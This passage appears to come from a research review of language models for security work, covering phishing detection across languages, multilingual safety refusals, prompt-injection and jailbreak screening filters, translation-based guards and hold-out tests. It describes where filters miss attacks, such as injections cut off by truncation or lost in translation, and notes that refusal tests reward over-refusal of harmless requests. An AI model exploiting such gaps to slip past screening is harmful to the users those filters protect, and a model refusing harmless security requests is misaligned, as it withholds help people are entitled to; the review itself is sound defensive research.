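The calls may also be unusually easy to tell apart, because the scam calls came from videos whose uploaders had already identified them as scams, and people may be more likely to post obvious ones. Eren and colleagues warn that the small dataset, the uneven audio quality and the way uploaders label their videos may have affected the scores. Their results show that models can do well on at least some scams in Turkish, but they did not test English calls, so they can't measure how performance differs between the two languages.

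### Newer models

All the models in these three studies have successors. GPT-4o, the only model in all three, dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since released several versions of GPT-5. Anthropic has replaced Claude 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, Google has replaced Gemini 1.5 and 2.5, and xAI has replaced Grok-3. The false-positive rates in Bangla may be much lower now, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with current models.

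Tests of newer models mostly do not examine the effect of language. *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?* (2025), a benchmark for academic settings, includes GPT-5, but its language test pairs Chinese prompts with English emails.

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) gives some idea of how well newer models can classify text messages. It includes results for SmishX, an existing detection system. Running on ChatGPT-5.4, SmishX correctly labelled 92.6% of phishing messages and 97.9% of legitimate ones. With DeepSeek-V3.1, an openly available model, the figures were 91.3% and 97.2%. These results are not broken down by language.

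The researchers re-examined the dataset before testing, and 28 of the 287 messages they counted as phishing had a different label in the original. One entry was a prank, though only someone who knew the context could tell. If people disagree about one phishing message in ten, a gap of a few percentage points between two languages could come from the labelling.

False alarms also occur with untranslated text. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile scams that people reported on Reddit, concludes that LLMs raise too many false alarms for real-world use. The models often detected scams built around a link, such as fake delivery or toll notices, but had trouble with scams that try to start a conversation. Better prompts may help somewhat. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) compares nine LLMs on real scams and finds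 that larger models generally do better, but good prompting substantially improves the smaller ones.

The largest collection of original non-English material comes from South Korea. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 185,300 scam cases with the Korean National Police. They used it to fine-tune (further train) small language models, which beat GPT-4o and Gemini by an average of 10% across nine tasks, from spotting scam conversations to finding the relevant law.

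That comparison favours the small models, since they had trained on police data and the commercial models had not. It also has no English counterpart, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o and Gemini lost accuracy because the material was Korean or because the tasks were specialised. Kim and colleagues release the harmless material but keep the scam conversations private so that criminals can't copy them. Other researchers can therefore use the data to measure false alarms, but not recall.

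### Few datasets outside English

*Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 public datasets that researchers use to study phishing by text message. Ten are in English. One mixes languages, but about 91% of its messages are in English and only 400 are in Hindi or Telugu. The table shows the other four.

| Dataset | Language | Scam or spam messages | Harmless messages |
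|---|---|---|---|
| Kor-Smishing | Korean | 615 | 42,594 |
| Bengali SMS Spam | Bangla | 1,403 | 1,199 |
| Bangla Barta | Bangla | 924 | 1,848 |
| MOZ-Smishing | Portuguese (Mozambique) | 552 | 2,009 |

One English dataset has 68,029 phishing messages, but Pritom and colleagues found no labelled public dataset for several widely spoken languages, including Mandarin, Spanish, French and Persian. They considered only articles in English, so they may have missed datasets described in other languages. Some datasets are private, including collections in Arabic, Swahili and Vietnamese.

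Flaws in the public datasets could make a detector look better or worse than it is. In the Korean dataset, phishing messages average 296 characters and harmless ones 41, so a program that only counted characters might do well. The spam label in the Bengali SMS Spam dataset covers unwanted advertising as well as fraud, so a model that correctly decided an advertisement was not a scam would be marked wrong.

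Even so, the two Bangla datasets together have about 3,000 harmless messages, many more than the 170 translated emails. Running current models on them would show whether the high false-positive rate persists in text originally written in Bangla. Text messages are shorter than emails, so the rates would not be directly comparable, but a very low false-positive rate would suggest that translation had caused much of the problem.

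Scams also differ between countries in ways that have little to do with language. About 86% of the messages in SmishTank, a recent collection from the United States, contain a web link. None of the phishing messages in the Mozambican dataset do, and many give a phone number instead. A tool that relies on checking links would have nothing to check in those messages, however well it handled Portuguese.

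## Why accuracy falls outside English and what reduces the loss

In the test of translated phishing emails, all three models raised more false alarms outside English, but the test could not show why. A model may split text in some languages into more pieces, or its training data may include little text in them. The filters around the model may have been trained mostly on English, and the decision threshold may be based only on English scores. These possible causes are hard to separate because they tend to affect the same languages. Most of the evidence also comes from other tasks, such as answering factual questions or refusing harmful requests.

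### Text split into more tokens

Before an LLM processes a message, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers build from a large sample of text. Words that are common in the sample get their own token, and rarer words are split into pieces. If the sample is mostly English, "password" is probably one token, while the Bengali word for it may take several.

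Extra tokens make a prompt slower and more expensive to process. They also count toward the limit on how much the model can read at once, so some entries in a long log may have to be left out. The fragments themselves may also lower accuracy, because each means little on its own and may have been rare in the model's training data.

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four open models the same factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and compared accuracy with the number of tokens per byte of text. On questions about capitals, Bengali and Urdu had high token counts and very low accuracy, while English and German had lower counts and higher accuracy. Counting per byte understates the difference in tokens per letter, because computers usually store a Bengali letter as three bytes and an English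 letter as one.

This is only a correlation. Models have also seen less Bengali and Urdu than English or German, which could lower accuracy even with an ideal tokeniser. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to train otherwise identical models with different tokenisers.

Developers can make a tokeniser more efficient. *VectraYX-Nano* (Santillana, 2026) describes a small Spanish model for cybersecurity. Its first tokeniser was trained on a sample that was 95% technical text, and it split "vulnerabilidad" into four or five tokens. The replacement was trained on equal parts of conversation and technical text, and it needs only one. A short greeting went from about 18 tokens to nine. Santillana gives no accuracy figures for the two versions, so it is unclear how much the change improved the model's answers.

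A larger vocabulary would further reduce the number of tokens needed for the same text, but it would also add parameters to the model. VectraYX-Nano's 16,384 vocabulary entries already account for about 20% of its 42 million parameters, and doubling them would raise the share to about 33%. Large commercial models can accommodate a larger vocabulary more easily, but their customers can't swap the tokeniser because the model was trained with it. Customers can only send less text. For logs, sending the stored fields avoids most of the problem.

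### Little training data in the language

Datta and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the models' average accuracy in English and how much it fell in the other languages.

| Task | English accuracy | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming capitals | 77% | −17% | −58% | −64% | −66% |
| Science, multiple choice | 61% | −11% | −31% | −31% | Not tested |
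| Humanities, multiple choice | 66% | −15% | −30% | −36% | Not tested |

The losses are relative to accuracy in English, so a 64% loss in Bengali means accuracy on capitals fell from 77% to about 28%. Accuracy fell least in German, which has far more training text than the other three languages. Larger models also tended to lose less. On the science questions in Bengali, the smallest model lost 47% of its English accuracy and the largest lost 14%.

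Some of the loss may come from errors in translation and marking. GPT-4o-mini translated the questions about capitals, and reviewers found mistakes in about 8% of a sample, mostly variant spellings of names. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer, a check that agreed with human judgement on more than 95% of English answers but only about 88% of answers in other languages. Such errors could explain a loss of several percentage points, but not a fall from 77% to 28%.

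Alert triage is probably more like the multiple-choice questions. A model asked to name the capital of a Texas county must recall an obscure fact, whereas a model judging an email has most of the evidence in front of it and chooses from a few labels. The smaller losses on multiple choice are therefore mildly encouraging, although losing a third of English accuracy is still a large drop.

The direct remedy is more training in the language. Spanish has plenty of everyday text, but much less about security. Santillana collected 170 million tokens for VectraYX-Nano, about half of them from Spanish Wikipedia articles that matched a list of security keywords. Film subtitles supplied most of the conversational text. An early version, trained only on technical material, replied to "hola" with an analysis of a software flaw, and later fine-tuning on conversations did not fix this. Santillana then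 trained the model on everyday Spanish first and kept including some of it after adding the technical text.

Collecting the text and training the model cost about $29 in computing. The model is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so an organisation can keep confidential incident reports on its own network.

Santillana tested the model in Spanish on three usable tasks. The first was to summarise a known software flaw, and the model earned points for mentioning expected keywords. The second was to choose the right tool for a question, such as a database of flaws or a list of malicious addresses. The third was ordinary conversation, which a person marked as pass or fail. The table includes other models that Santillana fine-tuned on Spanish security material, and GPT-4o without that training.

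| Model | Parameters | Flaw summaries | Tool choice | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectraYX-Nano | 42 million | 33.2% | 23.0% | 72.5% |
| SmolLM2, fine-tuned | 135 million | 33.4% | 16.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3 billion | 34.1% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 7 billion | 33.5% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | Not public | 33.3% | 61.5% | 63.1% |

The summary scores probably don't distinguish good summaries from bad ones, since those of a model with 42 million parameters and GPT-4o differ by only a tenth of a point. The expected keywords include the flaw's catalogue number, which is already in the question, and "CVSS", the name of a common severity scale. A stock reply containing both would get at least about a third of the points.

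VectraYX-Nano's 23% on tool choice is also weak, since guessing among the five tools would score about 20% if the questions were spread evenly across them. Its conversation scores for individual training runs are all round tenths, such as 0.6 and 0.8, which is odd for a test with 314 questions, but GPT-4o's 63.1% corresponds to 198 of 314. The two models' scores may not come from the same test, so VectraYX-Nano's apparent lead over GPT-4o is doubtful.

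A fourth task, sorting threats into five classes, would have been the closest to attack detection, but Santillana found that a programming error had sent the model empty prompts. The model's 20% score is what random guessing would get. The fine-tuned Qwen models scored 70% and 82% on the same task, which they could not have done without seeing the text. They may have taken a corrected version, but Santillana does not explain the difference.

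In the most useful result, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 88% on tool choice, against 61.5% for GPT-4o. The result comes from a single run, and only Qwen had been trained on the required answer format. Still, it suggests that an organisation would do better to fine-tune an existing multilingual model than to build a tiny one from scratch. None of these tests has an English counterpart, so they don't show whether Spanish training reduced any gap between Spanish and English accuracy.

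### Separating the model, the language and the message

Token counts and training data affect a language as a whole, but a single message can also be unusually hard in one language, for example because its slang has no equivalent. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to separate these effects. It studies whether LLMs refuse harmful requests, which is a different task from detecting attacks.

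Their method comes from educational testing, where item response theory estimates a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the pupil is an LLM, the question is a harmful request, and a refusal counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

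- θ is the model's general ability to respond safely.
- δ is the change in that ability in a particular language.
- β is the difficulty of the request in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language in general.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this request in this language, after allowing for γ.
- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose, with invented values, that α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0. The model responds safely in English with probability σ(2), or 88%. In a language where δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.5, the probability for a typical request falls to σ(1.2), or 77%. If one request also becomes vague in that language, so that τ = 2, the probability for that request falls to σ(−0.8), or 31%. A simple failure rate would combine these effects.

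The formula alone can't distinguish a language that is harder overall from one in which every request happens to be a little harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that behaved similarly across languages and kept τ close to zero for them. They also assumed that most of the other requests had only small language-specific effects.

The data came from MultiJail, a set of 315 requests, each in ten languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The researchers tested 16 models from five companies, most of them at four levels of output randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored them. Two of the researchers checked 300 scores; one agreed with 93% of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts and the other with 97%.

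Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, although earlier work had found that models were less safe in low-resource languages. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Across its configurations, Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones. GPT models more often matched the earlier finding and were least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

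Configurations of the same model are not independent, so these 22 are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be. With one setting per model, English was still the least safe language for six of the 16 models. On a second dataset, Zhang and colleagues also found that English was the least safe language in 22 of 53 configurations.

A model might seem safe in Bengali only because it doesn't understand the request. To check this, the researchers used another model to flag Grok replies that showed signs of incomprehension. It flagged about 2.2% of the Javanese, Swahili and Bengali replies, and excluding these changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

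Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it caused some of the most extreme values. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated requests and found noticeable or serious problems in 11% of them. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about heating it, and "drugs" had become "medicine". Some accurate translations also had high values of τ. The speakers examined 30 of these, and 12 involved ideas that were foreign to the culture or seemed less threatening in the other language.

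These results are only indirect evidence about attack detection. A security assistant has to judge text that somebody else wrote, and it may recognise an attack in that text even if it would answer a harmful request from its own user. This kind of test also doesn't penalise models for refusing too much. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as mostly or entirely harmless. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and a model that refused to help would have counted as safe.

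Higher refusal rates outside English may therefore reflect caution rather than skill. Grok-3's false alarms on the translated phishing emails fit this explanation, but the models and tasks differ, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

The statistical method would suit security messages well. Researchers could replace "safe response" with "correct verdict" and fit the formula separately to attacks and harmless messages, so that a model that labels too many messages as attacks would not appear accurate. They would also need to repeat each test, because Zhang and colleagues found that responses in low-resource languages varied more between attempts.

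### Screening filters trained mainly on English

Many LLM products include a screening filter, a separate classifier that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. In a security assistant, the filter might check an email for prompt injection before the model reads it. A filter trained mostly on English text can miss an injection written in another language. It can also block a harmless message, leaving the assistant without the evidence it needs.

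Datta and colleagues tested detectors for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Like a screening filter, a hallucination detector is a separate classifier that checks a model's work. Their best detectors were small neural networks that used the LLM's internal values as it began its answer to estimate whether the answer would be wrong.

The researchers trained the detectors on English alone, on all the languages together, or on the test language. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. The table shows one type of detector's average scores on questions about capitals.

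| Training data | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | About 62 | About 54 | About 56 | About 52 |
| All five languages | 72 | 68 | 71 | 67 |
| Tested language only | 74 | 70 | 71 | 70 |

The scores in the English-only row are calculated from the average percentage losses in the study's results table. The losses in its main text are slightly smaller and would raise these scores by one to three points. With either set of losses, a detector that scored 80 in English scored close to chance in Urdu.

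Training on all five languages brought the detectors within three points of those trained on the tested language. The extra volume of data can't be the main reason, because the detectors trained on a single language did at least as well with about a fifth as much. The improvement seems to come from having examples in the tested language. The detectors trained on all five languages still scored 11 points higher in English than in Urdu, at 78 and 67.

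The improvement was also smaller on some tasks. On multiple-choice science questions, Bengali scores were 19% lower than English scores after English-only training, and still 17% lower after training on all the languages.

Detectors trained in the right language lost much less accuracy than the models they checked. Datta and colleagues suggest this is because a detector only chooses between two labels, while a model writing an answer must repeatedly choose from a huge vocabulary. If the same holds for security assistants, a verdict of "phishing" or "safe" may be more reliable in Bengali than the explanation that comes with it. But the detectors read a model's internal values, which most customers of commercial products can't see. A filter that reads only text may behave differently.

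### Translating first

An organisation that can't retrain a filter can translate each message into English before filtering it. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that works this way. After translating a prompt, the filter compares it with known examples, runs a trained classifier on it, and uses a general language model to judge whether it fits the label "harmful". It then combines the scores and passes uncertain cases to a person.

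The table shows the developers' own results for the three LLMs that they tested in English and at least one other language.

| Protected LLM | Language | Attacks detected | False-positive rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 99.1% | 0.8% | 46 ms |
| GPT-4o | French | 98.7% | 1.0% | 49 ms |
| GPT-4o | Arabic | 97.5% | 1.5% | 51 ms |
| Claude 3 Opus | English | 99.5% | 0.6% | 42 ms |
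| Claude 3 Opus | French | 98.1% | 1.2% | 44 ms |
| Mistral 7B | English | 96.5% | 1.1% | 50 ms |
| Mistral 7B | Spanish | 96.2% | 1.4% | 53 ms |
| Mistral 7B | Arabic | 94.3% | 2.0% | 56 ms |

If the figures are right, a small gap between languages remains after translation. With GPT-4o, Sentra-Guard missed 0.9% of attacks in English and 2.5% in Arabic, and it raised nearly twice as many false alarms in Arabic. The results don't include a run without translation, so they can't show how much translation helped.

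There are also reasons to doubt the figures. The developers say in one place that they used one of their two main datasets for training, and in another that they used it only for testing. They report a test on 24,145 harmful prompts, although 15% of a dataset with about 28,000 entries would be roughly 4,200. The delay is also hard to explain. The general language model took 385 milliseconds when they tested it alone, yet the whole system, which includes the same kind of model and a translator, supposedly takes 47 milliseconds.

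Sentra-Guard would need changes to handle longer messages because it cuts every prompt to 64 tokens, which is only a few sentences. An instruction planted near the end of a longer email would be cut off. The developers also treat the translator as a trusted component, so their analysis does not cover attacks on it or harmful text that becomes harmless in translation.

Translation errors could matter a great deal in security. Some translation systems that Datta and colleagues tested turned the company name "Future Shop" into the Hindi for "shop of the future". A similar error in a phishing email would hide which company the sender was impersonating. Santillana used a small model to translate English security documents for training and saw mistranslations in about 5–10% of highly technical passages longer than 2,000 characters.

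Even a good translator can remove evidence of an attack. It may correct misspellings that would have made a reader suspicious, or replace an unusual character in a web address with an ordinary one. An assistant that reads translations should therefore check links, addresses and attachments in the original. Translation can also make a legitimate email sound odd, which may lead the assistant to flag it by mistake.

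### Thresholds set on English scores

Some detectors produce a risk score rather than a label, and the organisation chooses the score at which a message counts as an attack. A threshold chosen from English messages alone may work badly for other languages.

The table uses invented scores from 0 to 100. For each threshold, the first number is how many of 1,000 harmless messages the detector flags, and the second is how many of 100 attacks it flags.

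| Flag at or above | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 140 / 99 | 60 / 97 | 400 / 99 |
| 60 | 60 / 97 | 20 / 90 | 250 / 98 |
| 70 | 20 / 90 | 8 / 78 | 120 / 94 |
| 80 | 8 / 78 | 2 / 55 | 50 / 85 |
| 90 | 2 / 55 | 0 / 5 | 20 / 62 |

Suppose the analysts can handle a false-positive rate of 2%. In English, a threshold of 70 achieves this with 90% recall.

In language A, every message scores ten points lower than it would in English. At a threshold of 70, recall is only 78%. Lowering the threshold to 60 restores the English result of 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The lower scores don't change how the detector ranks messages, so the loss comes entirely from the threshold.

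Harmless messages and attacks have more similar scores in language B than in English. With the English threshold, recall is 94%, but false alarms rise to 12%. Bringing them back to 2% requires a threshold of 90, which lowers recall to 62%. A separate threshold for language B keeps the analysts' workload under control, but it leaves people who write in that language with much less protection than people who write in English.

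In a queue of 10,000 messages in language B, of which 1% are attacks, the stricter threshold would cut false alarms from 1,188 to 198 but raise missed attacks from 6 to 38. That is about 31 fewer false alarms for each additional missed attack. Whether this is a good trade depends on how long a false alarm takes to check and how much damage a missed attack could do, so the same false-positive rate may not be right for every language.

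AUROC shows in advance whether a new threshold could help, because it measures how well a detector ranks positive cases above negative ones, regardless of the threshold. Language A has the same AUROC as English, and language B has a lower one. The English-only hallucination detectors had an AUROC of about 52 in Urdu, close to the 50 expected from random guessing, so no threshold would have made them useful there.

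Adjusting the threshold also can't correct errors that affect only particular messages. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the general effect of a language, γ, was at most about 0.7 in either direction. The typical request-specific effect, τ, was 0.46, but the largest was above 8. If the same pattern holds for security messages, an adjusted threshold could offset γ but would still fail on messages with extreme values of τ.

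Setting a threshold requires labelled messages in the language. If a detector flags four of 200 harmless messages, its measured false-positive rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. If it flags 20 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 1.2% to 3.1%. The public Bangla text-message datasets have enough harmless examples for this, but many other languages have no comparable data.

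### Choosing a remedy

An organisation with a few hundred labelled messages in a language could first check whether its detector scores attacks higher than harmless messages. If it does, the easiest remedy is to set a new threshold for that language. This requires no change to the model and adds no delay, but the system must identify the language of each message and will need a rule for messages that mix languages. Assistants that return only "phishing" or "safe" may not let the organisation adjust the threshold.

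If the ranking is poor, the organisation can run the same messages through a translator and test again. This takes little work and shows whether translation helps with the organisation's own mail. It also measures the actual delay, which a published average can't predict for a different translator and longer texts. If confidential messages can't be sent to an outside translation service, the translator has to run locally and may be less accurate.

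Training on examples in the language takes the most effort but has the best evidence, although that evidence comes from hallucination detectors. A vendor with customers in many countries is better placed to do this than any single customer because it sees more attacks in each language. It could add those examples to the filter's training data without rebuilding the underlying model. If a language has very few recorded attacks, the vendor may have only translated English examples to train on, and it would still need some messages originally written in that language to test the result.

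## Detecting attacks that were absent from training

A vendor can train a security assistant on recorded attacks in another language, but not on an attack that nobody has recorded. Researchers estimate how well a tool would detect such attacks by leaving some known attacks out of its training data and then testing it on them. The interpretation of the result depends on how those attacks differ from the ones in the training data.

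| Sense of "new attack" | Example | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed vulnerability | An attack through a software flaw that nobody has reported | Replay attacks recorded before the flaw became public |
| Unseen attack family | A port scan (probing a computer for open services), for a detector trained only on password guessing | Keep a whole class of attack out of training |
| Reworded known attack | A familiar phishing email in better English | Alter known attacks |
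| Known attack in another environment | The same password spray at a company with different software | Keep a whole dataset out of training |
| Attack later than the training data | A scam that first appeared after the model's training data ended | Train on earlier data and test on later data |

### Zero-day attacks can look familiar

A zero-day attack exploits a vulnerability before the software's maker or the public knows about it. Researchers also use the term for any attack that is missing from a detector's training data. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, argue that these are different problems. They studied 42 recent incidents and two public collections, covering more than 900 vulnerabilities in all, and concluded that attacks on new vulnerabilities usually involved behaviour already seen in earlier attacks.

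The main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging library Log4j. If a program logged text from an attacker, Log4j could fetch and run the attacker's code. The flaw went unreported for more than eight years, but running code on someone else's machine is a very old goal for attackers.

A detector could therefore catch a zero-day attack without recognising anything new. If an intruder got in through Log4j and then installed well-known malware, a tool trained on that malware might raise an alert. But a tool that is good at flagging unusual behaviour may miss a zero-day attack that looks normal. Jibunoh and colleagues say attacks through the Heartbleed flaw often looked normal.

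Some of the evidence from Jibunoh and colleagues is circular. Both public collections list only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before disclosure, so every incident in them was bound to involve an undisclosed vulnerability. The claim about familiar behaviour rests mostly on the 42 incidents. Jibunoh and colleagues also point out that no machine-learning detector reported Log4Shell during those eight years, but an intrusion detector detects attacks, so it can't find a flaw that nobody is exploiting.

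### How hold-out tests work

An ordinary test splits one collection of data at random, so the training and test sets contain the same kinds of attack from the same sources, and sometimes nearly identical records from a single attack. A hold-out test excludes an entire attack class, dataset or time period from training.

To hold out a class, researchers:

1. Sort the attacks into classes, such as port scans and password guessing.
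2. Remove every example of one class from the training data.
3. Train the detector on the other classes and on harmless items.
4. Set the decision threshold on separate harmless items, without looking at the removed class.
5. Measure recall on the removed class and the false-positive rate on further harmless items.
6. Repeat the process for each class.

The network, the recording software and the harmless traffic stay the same, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work at another organisation. The result also depends on how the researchers divide attacks into classes, because a removed class is easy to detect if a similar one stays in the training data.

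Holding out a dataset means training without anything from one source, including its harmless items. This is closer to installing a tool at a new organisation, but it changes several things at once. If recall falls, the cause could be the attacks, the format of the records, how they were labelled or, if it also changed, the language. The remaining datasets may also contain the same attacks, in which case the test measures how well the tool handles a new environment rather than a new kind of attack.

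To hold out a period, researchers train the detector and set its threshold on data from before a chosen date, then test it on later data. Of the three methods, this is the closest to real use. However, most of the later attacks may be of familiar kinds. If 95% of them are, a detector can reach 95% recall and still miss every new one. A dataset that covers only a few days also leaves little time for attacks to change.

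None of these procedures includes an attacker who studies the detector and adapts to it. That requires a separate test in which people or programs try to get past the detector.

### What a pretrained model may already know

Hold-out tests rely on researchers controlling everything a detector has learned. With an LLM, they usually control only the fine-tuning. The model has already learned from a huge body of text in pretraining, and its developer may not publish a list of its contents.

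Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a recent model on many kinds of attack but leaves out Log4Shell. The model may well have been pretrained on articles about Log4Shell, samples of the malicious text and rules for detecting it, in which case the attack is not new to it. The tool names in Nikitchuk's simulated attacks on Windows posed a similar problem.

Knowledge of past attacks is useful in a security assistant, but it doesn't show how the assistant would handle an attack that nobody has written about. A more serious problem is that the pretraining text may have included the test data and its labels, in which case the model may reproduce memorized labels instead of working out the answers. Public datasets have this risk, and it grows over time as more people copy and discuss them.

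A better test uses attacks that first became public after the model's training data ended. The relevant date is when the attack was first described publicly, because a dataset published this year may contain ten-year-old attacks. Researchers also have to count data from any later fine-tuning by the developer as training data, and turn off web search, which could retrieve a description of the attack during the test.

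Recall can also be compared on attacks from before and after the model's training cutoff. Much higher recall on the earlier attacks would suggest that prior exposure helped, though the later attacks might be harder. Detectors trained from scratch, such as conventional network traffic detectors, avoid the problem of prior exposure.

### Prompt classifiers on unfamiliar datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much ordinary tests overstate the accuracy of classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which an organisation could use as screening filters. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included requests for harmful content, prompt injections, attempts to extract secret information, and jailbreaks, which try to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules.

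The classifiers used an LLM's internal values at the end of a prompt to estimate whether the prompt was malicious. For the hold-out test, Fomin trained a classifier on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, then repeated this for each dataset. Fomin treated two very similar datasets as one, so there were 17 rounds.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, AUROC fell from 99.6 in an ordinary test to 91.2 in the hold-out test. Guessing scores 50. Three other models all scored above 99 in the ordinary test and lost between about 8 and 17 points in the hold-out test.

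Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each test set with and without related training data. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Half attacks, half harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
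| Qualifire | 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the differences are approximate. The Enron result is the most relevant to email screening. All the Enron emails are harmless, so every error is a false alarm, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. At those rates, a queue of 10,000 emails with 1% attacks would produce about 1,723 false alarms instead of 79.

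Results also varied between attacks of the same type and between models. The Llama classifier detected 99% of the prompts in InjecAgent, a held-out dataset of instructions planted in the output of software tools. The classifier built on Qwen-3.5-2B, a smaller model, detected none of them. The Llama classifier detected 56% of the prompts in a held-out dataset of multilingual jailbreaks, but both the source and the mix of languages were unusual, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

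Some harmless prompts appeared in more than one dataset, so removing one dataset left copies of some of its prompts in the training data. The hold-out test may therefore understate false alarms slightly.

### Shortcuts in the training data

One possible reason for the loss is that the classifiers partly learned to recognise datasets. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also determines the label. For example, every Mosscap prompt comes with the same instructions and secret password, so a classifier could score well on Mosscap by recognising those instructions.

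Fomin looked for such shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an LLM's internal values into features that are easier to interpret. A classifier gives each feature a weight, which shows how strongly the feature counts towards a verdict of "malicious". Fomin compared each weight before and after removing a dataset:

retention of feature j = the lowest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

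A retention near 1 means that a feature is about equally useful whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama classifier, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. The share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Six of the 14 seemed to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts well when all the datasets were present, so a simpler check would not have flagged them. One of these kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset.

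Removing all 14 shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the lower hold-out scores. Other features may have carried the same information. Removing broader patterns that identified the datasets lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, perhaps because some of those patterns also help identify attacks. None of the seven standard remedies in the study raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

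Fomin then left whole categories of attack out of the training data. Accuracy on requests for harmful content was 45% when the training data contained none of them and 71% when only one dataset of them was missing. For injections planted in outside data, accuracy was about 62% either way. Training on other datasets of planted injections apparently did little to help the classifier detect attacks from the missing one, so more data of the same type may not be enough.

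An organisation without access to a model's internal values can ask an LLM directly whether a text contains an attack. Fomin tried this with four prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, and the results depended heavily on the wording. With the plainest prompt, the model found 11% of planted injections and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless texts. When told to act as a security analyst, it found 93%, but it also flagged 19% of harmless texts overall and 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Its high recall on unfamiliar attacks came largely from flagging nearly everything in some sources.

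### Network detectors on unfamiliar attack families

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested the same four detectors on attacks that were new in two different senses. The detectors, none of which is an LLM, read flows, which are numerical summaries of network connections with details such as duration and packet size. Two detectors, Random Forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. The other two, 1D-CNN and FT-Transformer, are small neural networks.

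Zaro had planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and held out whole attack families only to check that the substitute was realistic. Results on the altered attacks and the held-out families differed so much that the comparison became the subject of the study.

The data came from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of simulated attacks and normal traffic. Removing duplicates left about 1.7 million flows. Zaro set each detector's threshold to give a false-positive rate of about 1%. Zaro then altered the known attacks by changing 42 features that an attacker could influence, such as packet size and timing. A typical feature could change by up to about a factor of two. Zaro used several methods to search for the changes most likely to fool each detector.

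For the hold-out test, Zaro removed one of six attack families from training and measured recall on it. The table shows averages over five runs. It has no separate rows for two small families, but the overall average for unseen families includes them.

| Recall at about 1% false positives | Random Forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
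| Altered known attacks, worst result | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Unseen families, average of six | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| Unseen floods from many machines | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unseen floods and similar attacks from one machine | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Unseen password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Unseen port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |

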